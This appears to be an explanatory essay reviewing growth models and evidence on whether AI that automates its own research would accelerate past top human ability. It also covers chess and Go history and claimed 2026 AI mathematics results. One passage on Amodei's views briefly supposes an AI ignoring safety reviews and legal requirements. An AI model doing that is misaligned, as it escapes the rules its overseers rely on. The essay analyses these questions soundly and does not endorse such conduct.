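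Robots could also speed up laboratories and factories, although they would not make cells divide any faster. Someone discussing Amodei's essay guessed that human-like robots would make experiments at least ten times faster than having people carry them out. *The industrial explosion* describes how such gains could build on themselves. If robots build robots, their number grows at a constant rate while the technology stays the same, and that rate doubles if improvements make robots twice as easy to build.

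### Estimating how hard the technologies are

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, expects a population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research, which is half of the argument for such claims. But the research group thinks almost nobody has worked out the other half, how hard the technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, fixing assumptions about the number and ability of the AI workers, and estimating how long they would take to build it.

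Estimates of this kind have been made before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples from the successes. It argues that calculations about expert-level AI would be informative even if superintelligence is hard to imagine, because if a billion expert-level AIs could build nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. But in that case, the smarter ones would not be needed to get nanotechnology quickly.

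The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's work on energy. Binder designs a solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, using panels meant to last one year instead of twenty-five, and finds that it could double in size every ten days to a month, even allowing for factories and transport. Greenblatt's forecast of ten-billion-fold growth in energy over eight years requires 33 doublings, about one every three months, which is slower than Binder's rate. But Binder's system would cover all the land on Earth after eight or nine doublings. The other 24 or so would have to happen in space, which the design does not address. Binder also thinks that making robots and chips might hold growth back more than energy does.

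The estimate depends on a lot of robots and a few technologies that companies have not yet deployed on a large scale, not on AI that is cleverer than a genius. Greenblatt may be right that the world could change much faster than Amodei forecasts, but that wouldn't show that returns to intelligence are high, because much of the growth would come from the number of robots.

### Complements and substitutes

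*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), by an AI researcher and an economist, extends the question to the whole economy. It separates intelligence tasks, which people could do remotely, from physical ones, and combines the two with a standard economic formula. The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

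Suppose physical output P stays at 1 while intelligence output I rises from 1 to 100, and the two have equal weight. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, total output is 2PI / (P + I), which rises from 1 to 1.98 and stays below 2 however large I becomes. If the elasticity is 2, total output is ((√P + √I) / 2)², which rises from 1 to about 30 and has no upper limit.

Kording and Marinescu take their main value for the elasticity, which is below 1, from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in manufacturing. Saturation follows from that choice, so the model clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. They support the choice with evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that among the highest earners cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. This is weak support for a claim about science, because pay is a poor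 measure of discovery and everyone studied was human. They also grant that technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise the elasticity. Better simulation would turn physical experiments into virtual ones in this way.

### Whether thinking has its own ceiling

There may be little room left to improve thinking itself. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, discusses a version of this idea from the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, so improving it is like making a ball rounder, and at some point the ball is round enough. He thinks individual people have not reached that point, but can get most of the advantages that machines have by using notebooks, computers and other tools.

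Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many real-world tasks have an irreducible error, just as nobody can expect to call a fair coin correctly more than half the time. They think trained people are already near that limit for many tasks, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. If they are right, AI forecasters should catch up with the best human teams and then stay near their level.

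Smith takes the idea seriously but thinks AI could still transform the economy, partly because some regularities may be too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. Linguists looked for simple laws of language for decades with little success, and then models learned to write fluently without anyone finding the laws. Smith raises the possibility that plasma or turbulent air works the same way, in which case AI might learn to control it without a theory that would fit in a textbook. AI would again be relying on its capacity to handle a great deal of data at once, which may not have the ceiling that Chollet describes for human-style reasoning.

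### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that AI research done by AI would quickly produce general ability. The title comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects AI systems doing research while confined to a data centre to produce systems that score better and better on tests without becoming much better at curing Alzheimer's disease or running a large company.

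Reed claims that AI becomes good at what it gets to practise. Programmers leave their work online as code, but for most other jobs the internet holds descriptions and advice, with no record of anyone doing the work step by step. Reed compares learning from such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, writes persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Learning more from each example would not help with jobs for which there are no examples.

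Reed thinks simulation fails for two reasons. The first is a form of the Evaluation Problem, since the AI researchers would have no real access to the tasks they were trying to improve at. Automatic graders are unreliable even in programming. On SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. The second reason, which Reed calls more speculative, is that some information does not exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will choose until they choose, so a simulator cannot supply the answer. Superintelligence would then come later, as companies put AI to work across the economy and learn from the results, or rebuild parts of the economy themselves.

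This argument applies the ten-year programme to AI itself, because slow contact with the world would limit how able the systems become as well as what they achieve. Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess. People learn new jobs with far less practice than current models need, and if researchers could build systems that learn as quickly, a short period of real-world experience might be enough. Reed replies that nobody can develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But mathematics, software, games and old laboratory records are fairly varied, and researchers can withhold one field from a system and then measure how quickly it learns that field.

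By definition, genius-level AI matches top experts in most fields, so it would already have overcome much of the difficulty that Reed describes. His argument is stronger as a reason to doubt that excellence at AI research leads quickly to genius across fields.

### A slower pace by choice

Amodei told Douthat that AI which didn't have to care about people could perhaps go off to Mars, build automated factories and create its own society. He wants AI to improve human society instead, and he thinks there is a maximum rate at which it can do so humanely. This fits his earlier remark that a tame pace is good for society, but it differs from the claim that experiments make a slow pace unavoidable.

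In the ten-year programme, some of the six years might consist of safety reviews and legal requirements. Greater intelligence would not remove these, but a government could, and AI could ignore them. Amodei assumes that well-aligned AI would respect such constraints, and he treats AI that doesn't as a separate matter of risk. His limit therefore includes both biological constraints, such as how fast cells grow, which apply even to a reckless government, and rules that slow only those who follow them.

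## Mathematical models of AI that improves itself

Research on AI software needs ideas, code, and computers to test them on, but it doesn't require growing cells or following patients. A population of genius-level AIs would produce plenty of ideas and code. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who could then improve the software again. This loop speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find, and slows down if it doesn't.

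Good did not make that comparison when he predicted an intelligence explosion in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, made it the subject of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much a system would gain by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, and looked for clues in the evolution of the human brain and the history of computer chess. Economists have since written the problem as equations that they can fit to data.

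### The standard model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the example, one AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. If each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, with twice as many researchers to write them, it takes three quarters as long. In the example, infinitely many doublings therefore happen within eight months. Such accelerating AI progress, driven by better algorithms alone, is called a software intelligence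 explosion.

Now suppose that every doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three months, the third takes four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. Ideas get harder to find whether the multiplier is one and a half or three, but progress accelerates when the multiplier is below two, because the workforce doubles each time.

Researchers express this balance as r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In the accelerating example r is about 1.7, and in the slowing example it is about 0.6. If r is exactly 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, and a workforce twice as large does it in the same time.

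Most published models rely on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how it applies to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to add researchers who work at the same time, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, L equals the stock of chips multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. With the chips fixed, the equation becomes:

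dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

If λ equals β, A grows by the same percentage every month. If λ is larger, that percentage keeps rising. Since r is λ/β, its threshold is again 1.

### Ten doublings

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months and researchers don't get in one another's way, so λ is 1. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

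| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 19 months | 98 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 171 years | 341 years |

The formula doesn't include human ability, so crossing the threshold of 1 doesn't determine whether AI gets past the genius level. At 0.8, AI still makes the same thousandfold gain, but in eight years instead of two. Values slightly above and below 1 give similar results for the first few doublings but differ enormously later.

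If r is 0.5, the first five doublings take about ten years and the next five take more than three centuries. The model starts when AI takes over the research, which is roughly when it reaches the genius level, so a low r could look much like a plateau near that level.

That result depends on a fixed stock of chips, and companies keep buying more. If the stock grows steadily and r is below 1, the same equation implies that software eventually doubles r/(1 − r) times for every doubling of the chips. That is once if r is 0.5 and four times if r is 0.8. Progress would then level off completely only if the stock of chips stopped growing.

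A thousandfold gain in efficiency also isn't a thousandfold gain in intelligence. Under the relationship between computing power and error that Ord described to 80,000 Hours, training an AI with a thousand times as much effective computing power would cut its error by only about 29 percent. Ord points out that these mathematical models describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but they don't get cleverer. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on its own intelligence. How much that would add isn't measured in the model.

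Acceleration would also eventually reach a limit. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite progress. He takes the infinity in the equations as a sign that some factor they omit must take over first, just as exponential growth in nature usually turns out to be the start of an S-shaped curve. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero at the physical limit, but see no good reason for that limit to be only slightly above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research.

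*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives the main published estimate of the distance, putting the ceiling between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements above that first system. Even the low end, a millionfold improvement, is about twenty doublings. But the estimate is based on interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. One author later called the figures especially speculative and agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider than the paper's range.

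### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected such comparisons, mostly from Epoch AI. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for how much AI systems learn from each trial, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. This gives about 4, but they distrust that figure.

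Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what the data leave out. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by giving them better tools, and new abilities are worth more than efficiency alone. They thought each of these might double r, and arrived at a range of about 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more chips each year, which would not happen in a software intelligence explosion. The adjustments are reasonable guesses, but each is big enough to move r across the threshold.

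Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI, made new estimates and explained why no one should rely on them. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimate was 1.9 for language models, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 3.2, and 1.3 for computer vision, with a range from 0.7 to 2.1.

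Paper counts miss ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of the network, and much of the inspiration for them came from computer vision. Effort outside the leading companies probably grew more slowly than effort inside them, so counting all the effort would probably raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software improvement, so they had to assume the rate stayed constant.

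They have a deeper worry about the equation itself. Jones designed it for an economy whose research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while a software intelligence explosion would multiply the workforce by large factors within a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can be done in parallel. With infinitely many researchers, it predicts infinite progress immediately, although some experiments can't start until others have finished. Ho and Whitfill add that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak early language model, would probably do little for the world.

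They also estimated r from OpenAI's spending and staff after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, instead of counting papers. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and the efficiency of training roughly threefold. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, these rates give an r of about 0.96. This is lower than the estimate from papers because the rapid growth in computing power counts as research effort.

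### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Those OpenAI figures show how much of the past research effort consisted of machines. If a company multiplies its AI researchers but keeps the same chips, it may run short of experiments, as the ten-year research programme did. Kording and Marinescu applied the elasticity of substitution, σ, to the whole economy. Here it measures how easily extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

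Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ implies for the loop once AI can replace human researchers and the chips stay fixed:

- If σ is above 1, thinking can stand in for experiments, and an explosion requires only that r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, both inputs always matter, and r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must be above 1.
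- If σ is below 1, a fixed number of experiments caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

Ho and Whitfill applied the middle case to their own estimates. Labour's share is about a third, so every value of r falls to a third of its original value, and all are then below 1. For language models, r falls from 1.9 to 0.63. If the first doubling took four months, ten doublings would then take about 38 years.

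A value of σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large speed-up. If labour and experiments carry equal weight, unlimited labour speeds up research by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). This is 2 when σ is 0.5, about 30 when it is 0.83, and 512 when it is 0.9. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the same figure for 0.83. AI progress running thirty times as fast for even a few months would probably carry AI well past the genius level. The article also quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

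Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the percentage by which a cost-cutting company raises its computing power per employee when computing power gets 1 percent cheaper relative to labour. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. Companies that switch heavily towards computing power as it gets cheaper must find it easy to substitute computing power for labour.

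Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make thinking a good substitute for computing power. But researchers may have to test ideas on models close in size to the best existing ones, in which case the number of large experiments a company can afford is what matters. Their second estimate, which used that number as an input, was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace large experiments at all.

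The estimates disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Leading models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose even faster than salaries. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. If its price is measured per calculation, computing power got cheaper, and the growing share implies that companies were using it to replace other things. But if its price is measured per large experiment, they spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which implies that they couldn't replace it.

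The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to estimate many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources. They also assumed that in every year, every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

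It remains unclear how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This is encouraging, but Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability of this kind doesn't help the self-improvement loop, because experiments that are always a thousand times smaller than the best model still have to grow along with it. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that the experiments they need shrink relative to the models they build. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they invent.

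### More researchers or better ones

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can equal one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

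Tadepalli, of the research centre GovAI, splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work each chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total output. With Tadepalli's main value for σ between tasks, 0.61, even unlimited computing power would raise research output at most about sixfold if AI could do half of all tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 percent. If only capability improves, the same total amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

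Each kind of progress has its own return, which works like r, and an explosion requires both returns to be above 1. The weaker return determines whether growth accelerates in the long run.

To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli divided the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and got 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of task that AI can complete half the time. This length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and an earlier analysis attributed 46 percent of the growth to software. Given how research work is divided between short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. The estimate for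 capability returns is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence, and 49 percent produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against treating that share as a probability. The finding that efficiency is the weaker return is more robust and held in 80 percent of simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would reduce the uncertainty more than any other improvement to the model.

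In the model, a deliberate cap that lowered efficiency returns by about 6 percent from the main estimate would prevent an explosion, however fast capability grew. But the main estimate may be off by a factor of two in either direction, so a government could not know whether a 6 percent cut was enough or pointless.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, which are the main concern of Whitfill and Wu. It also doesn't cover full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks. Nor can it represent AI that does a task better than any person could, which is its most serious limitation for the question of whether AI would improve beyond the greatest scientists. The model treats such skill only as extra efficiency, as if a brilliant choice of research direction were worth some number of ordinary ones.

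### Data and training time

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews these bottlenecks together. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both Eth and Davidson. They estimate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current systems, OpenAI could already run the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) a day, and a researcher's working day takes about 500,000.

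The review concludes from limited data that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's figures over three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start within about 17 months.

This calculation leaves out shortages of chips and data, and it depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas in Jones's model it normally makes progress at most twice as fast. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. Chan and colleagues describe other biases in r. Software and computing power grew together, so some gains credited to ideas may have come from more chips, which would make r too high.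 Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make r too low. They are also based on the cost of training a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running one.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on experiments mixed, for the same reasons that Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. The standard equation also has no term for data, so it doesn't account for a possible shortage of training data, which could slow progress after 2028. Ho and Whitfill consider it possible that most past software gains came from better data. If so, more AI researchers would not necessarily speed up progress.

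The loop could keep generating its own data about AI research, because AI can change a program, run it and see whether the result improved. Chan and colleagues, like Reed, doubt that this would work as well in fields such as biology. If they are right, a software intelligence explosion might produce superhuman AI researchers some time before superhuman biologists.

Training a leading model can also take three months or more. In the table above, every doubling from the fourth onwards takes less than three months if r is 1.25, so either each training run has to produce several doublings or the runs have to get shorter. Eth and Davidson suggest dividing efficiency gains between shorter runs and more effective computing power. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its runs a third as long and still train with ten times as much effective computing power.

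Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if each cycle of self-improvement takes less time than the last, with the length approaching zero. If the cycle length is fixed, growth could still be faster than exponential, provided each generation made a bigger jump than the one before. AI might improve by a factor of 2 in one cycle, 4 in the next and 16 in the third. Most models leave this pattern out because they are built on a power of A, and any faster-than-exponential growth in them reaches infinity in a finite time. The difference hardly matters for whether AI would pass the level of the greatest human scientists, since a few large jumps would be enough.

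METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) introduces a set of simple models of AI that improves itself, which two METR researchers developed with seven other economists. Chan and colleagues cite this work for the view that AI does not yet contribute enough to research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, though they think newer systems are probably approaching that point.

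### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind rest on unjustified assumptions about growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice.

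Thorstad uses a model from Bostrom to show how strong the claim of accelerating growth is. In the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Doubling every two years would also be extraordinarily fast, but a thousandfold increase would then take twenty years. Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that it is not enough to show that accelerating growth is possible or to extend a recent trend. In 1960, a well-known model of world population fitted the same kind of curve to past growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

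Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put in 18 times as much research effort.

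The best reply to Thorstad comes from his own example of chips. Over those 43 years capacity doubled about 21 times, and an 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings, so r for chips was roughly 5. Eth and Davidson report about 5 for AI chips and 7 for computer hardware in general, although they suspect both are too high. As Thorstad says, each improvement to chips was harder than the last, but progress would still have accelerated sharply if chips could have done the research that improved them. Because r already accounts for the falling productivity of research, that fall does not by itself show that r is below 1.

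The comparison with chip research is somewhat too favorable to software. Effort in chip research includes growing spending on laboratories and machines, and AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would not have that help. Drug research shows that returns can also be much worse. Thorstad has a stronger case for doubting that any growth rate would last. Ho and Whitfill similarly warn that the Jones equation has never been tested on growth anywhere near this fast.

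*Rebooting the singularity* defends a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, in which there is a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. This version doesn't require AI to surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, and it could be true even if acceleration stopped after a few years. AI could also pass the genius level without any explosion, as it does in the table when r is 0.8. Thorstad's argument is mainly about how fast and how far AI would improve after reaching human level, so it gives little support to a capability plateau.

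Another of his reasons, as the forum post *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* presents it, is that even a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion, because no algorithm can run faster than its slowest part. This holds in the long run if nothing can replace the slow part, as in Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ near zero. If σ is 0.83, research could still become up to about thirty times as fast before the bottleneck stopped the acceleration.

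## What happened in fields where AI reached the best humans

Growth models extrapolate to conditions nobody has observed. But in several fields, programs have already caught up with the best people, so researchers can check whether progress slowed at that point. Chess and Go have the longest records. Most of the evidence from mathematics, forecasting, medicine and freelance work dates from 2026.

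### Chess and Go

Chess players compare their strength by Elo rating, a scale on which a 200-point lead means scoring about three points out of four. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) put the human range at about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the highest human rating on record. Programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play. They then took about 49 years to pass the best humans, and about 11 more to reach the strongest play of 2020.

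Chess programs took decades to cross the range of human ability, which counts against the argument that AI will cross it quickly because it is narrow.

Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best humans. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows the yearly leader of a Swedish rating list for chess computers. The leader had 1631 points in 1984 and passed human level in 2005, on an ordinary desktop chip. (IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, eight years earlier on purpose-built hardware.) Ratings rose by nearly 60 points a year until 2005 and by about 45 points a year after that, with the best engines reaching around 3,500 by 2020. The strongest human player in history could expect to score about 3 out of 100 in a hundred-game match against such an engine. Engines mostly play one another, so their ratings match the human scale only roughly.

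The later gains still came from faster hardware and better algorithms. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes matches between old and new versions of the engine Stockfish at different speeds. It attributes 30 to 50 percent of the recent progress to hardware and the rest to algorithms.

The game itself eventually limits chess engines. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, and an engine can't raise its rating much by drawing. The best engines now draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them start from positions that favour one side.

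Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, reaching it in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Progress was very fast at the end. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from games against itself and had beaten the version that played Lee by 100 games to none.

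People have also improved by studying the programs. AI Impacts thinks the record human chess rating is probably higher than it would have been without them, but human players have not come close to catching up.

In both games, AI kept improving past the level of the best humans. People wrote the better engines, so this is not evidence about whether AI progress speeds up once AI improves itself.

### Mathematics before October 2026

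A year earlier, AI was at best a useful assistant to research mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a team tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems in 2025. The system slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have found any one of the improvements in a few months.

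Progress was much faster in the summer of 2026. In August OpenAI announced ten new results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Finding them would have cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's public prices, and people then used the same model to write the papers. On 28 August OpenAI began training another model. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the new model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

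### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 papers by that internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, roughly one in eleven of the about 4,000 problems it had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6 percent of all the problems given.

People did little of the work on each result. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues guess that this much computing costs between $100 and $1,000.

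People chose the problems, and many of the papers needed rewriting before other mathematicians could use them. In *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), four mathematicians invite colleagues to help revise the papers because they can be hard to follow and leave out citations. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because one had a sign error and the other two relied on that paper.

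As for originality, only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which a program might find by trying many cases. The rest needed a general argument. One of them proves that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known this for whole-number solutions since 1970. They had hoped to extend it with a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof does not need such a formula.

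The most striking result concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at ½. Until October, nobody had ruled out zeros in any band of fixed width within that strip. The model proved that there are none beyond ⅞ and, by symmetry, none below ⅛.

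Leech and colleagues report one opinion that this proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis contains little that is new. The paper presenting the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the number theorist Frank Calegari thought that nobody had imagined proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis without also proving the full hypothesis. Unlike most of the other results, the proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took far more computing. Human experts have since worked through it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

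A success rate of one in eleven is more impressive than it may sound, because these problems were unsolved and any mathematician in the world could have tried them. But many of them may have received little human attention, so solving some of them is weaker evidence of ability beyond the best humans.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In August an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the full Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but raised the known minimum share of zeros on the centre line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

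He published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. This is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Within a day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran the proof through several independent checkers.

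Alpöge guided Claude with his expertise through months of repeated work, according to a Quanta Magazine account relayed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he started with an easier setting, then switched to another that offered a chance of combining two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to the same report. The proof is therefore evidence about an expert working with AI more than about AI alone.

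The argument's originality is hard to judge because nobody has understood it yet. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. One number theorist told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Perhaps Claude's main advantage was that it could use all of that at once. Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that he didn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing power. He first compared Alpöge to someone taking a book off a library shelf, then agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive.

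Brian Conrad, another number theorist, called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari disagreed. He thinks proving and understanding used to go together and are now separate. In his view, the work on the Riemann hypothesis can begin now that there is a proof to read.

### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December Anthropic posted a very different kind of result, a five-page paper with Claude as its author. Multiplying by a square matrix of complex numbers always keeps the vectors on some line through the origin on that same line. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting of quantum mechanics. They wanted to know whether every well-behaved linear operation there keeps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace within itself. Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing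 an operation that has no such subspace.

*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks. People therefore seem to have done much less here than Alpöge did. The proof is short, which suggests that mathematicians had lacked an idea more than labour, but a system that tries a great many constructions could find a good one without much insight.

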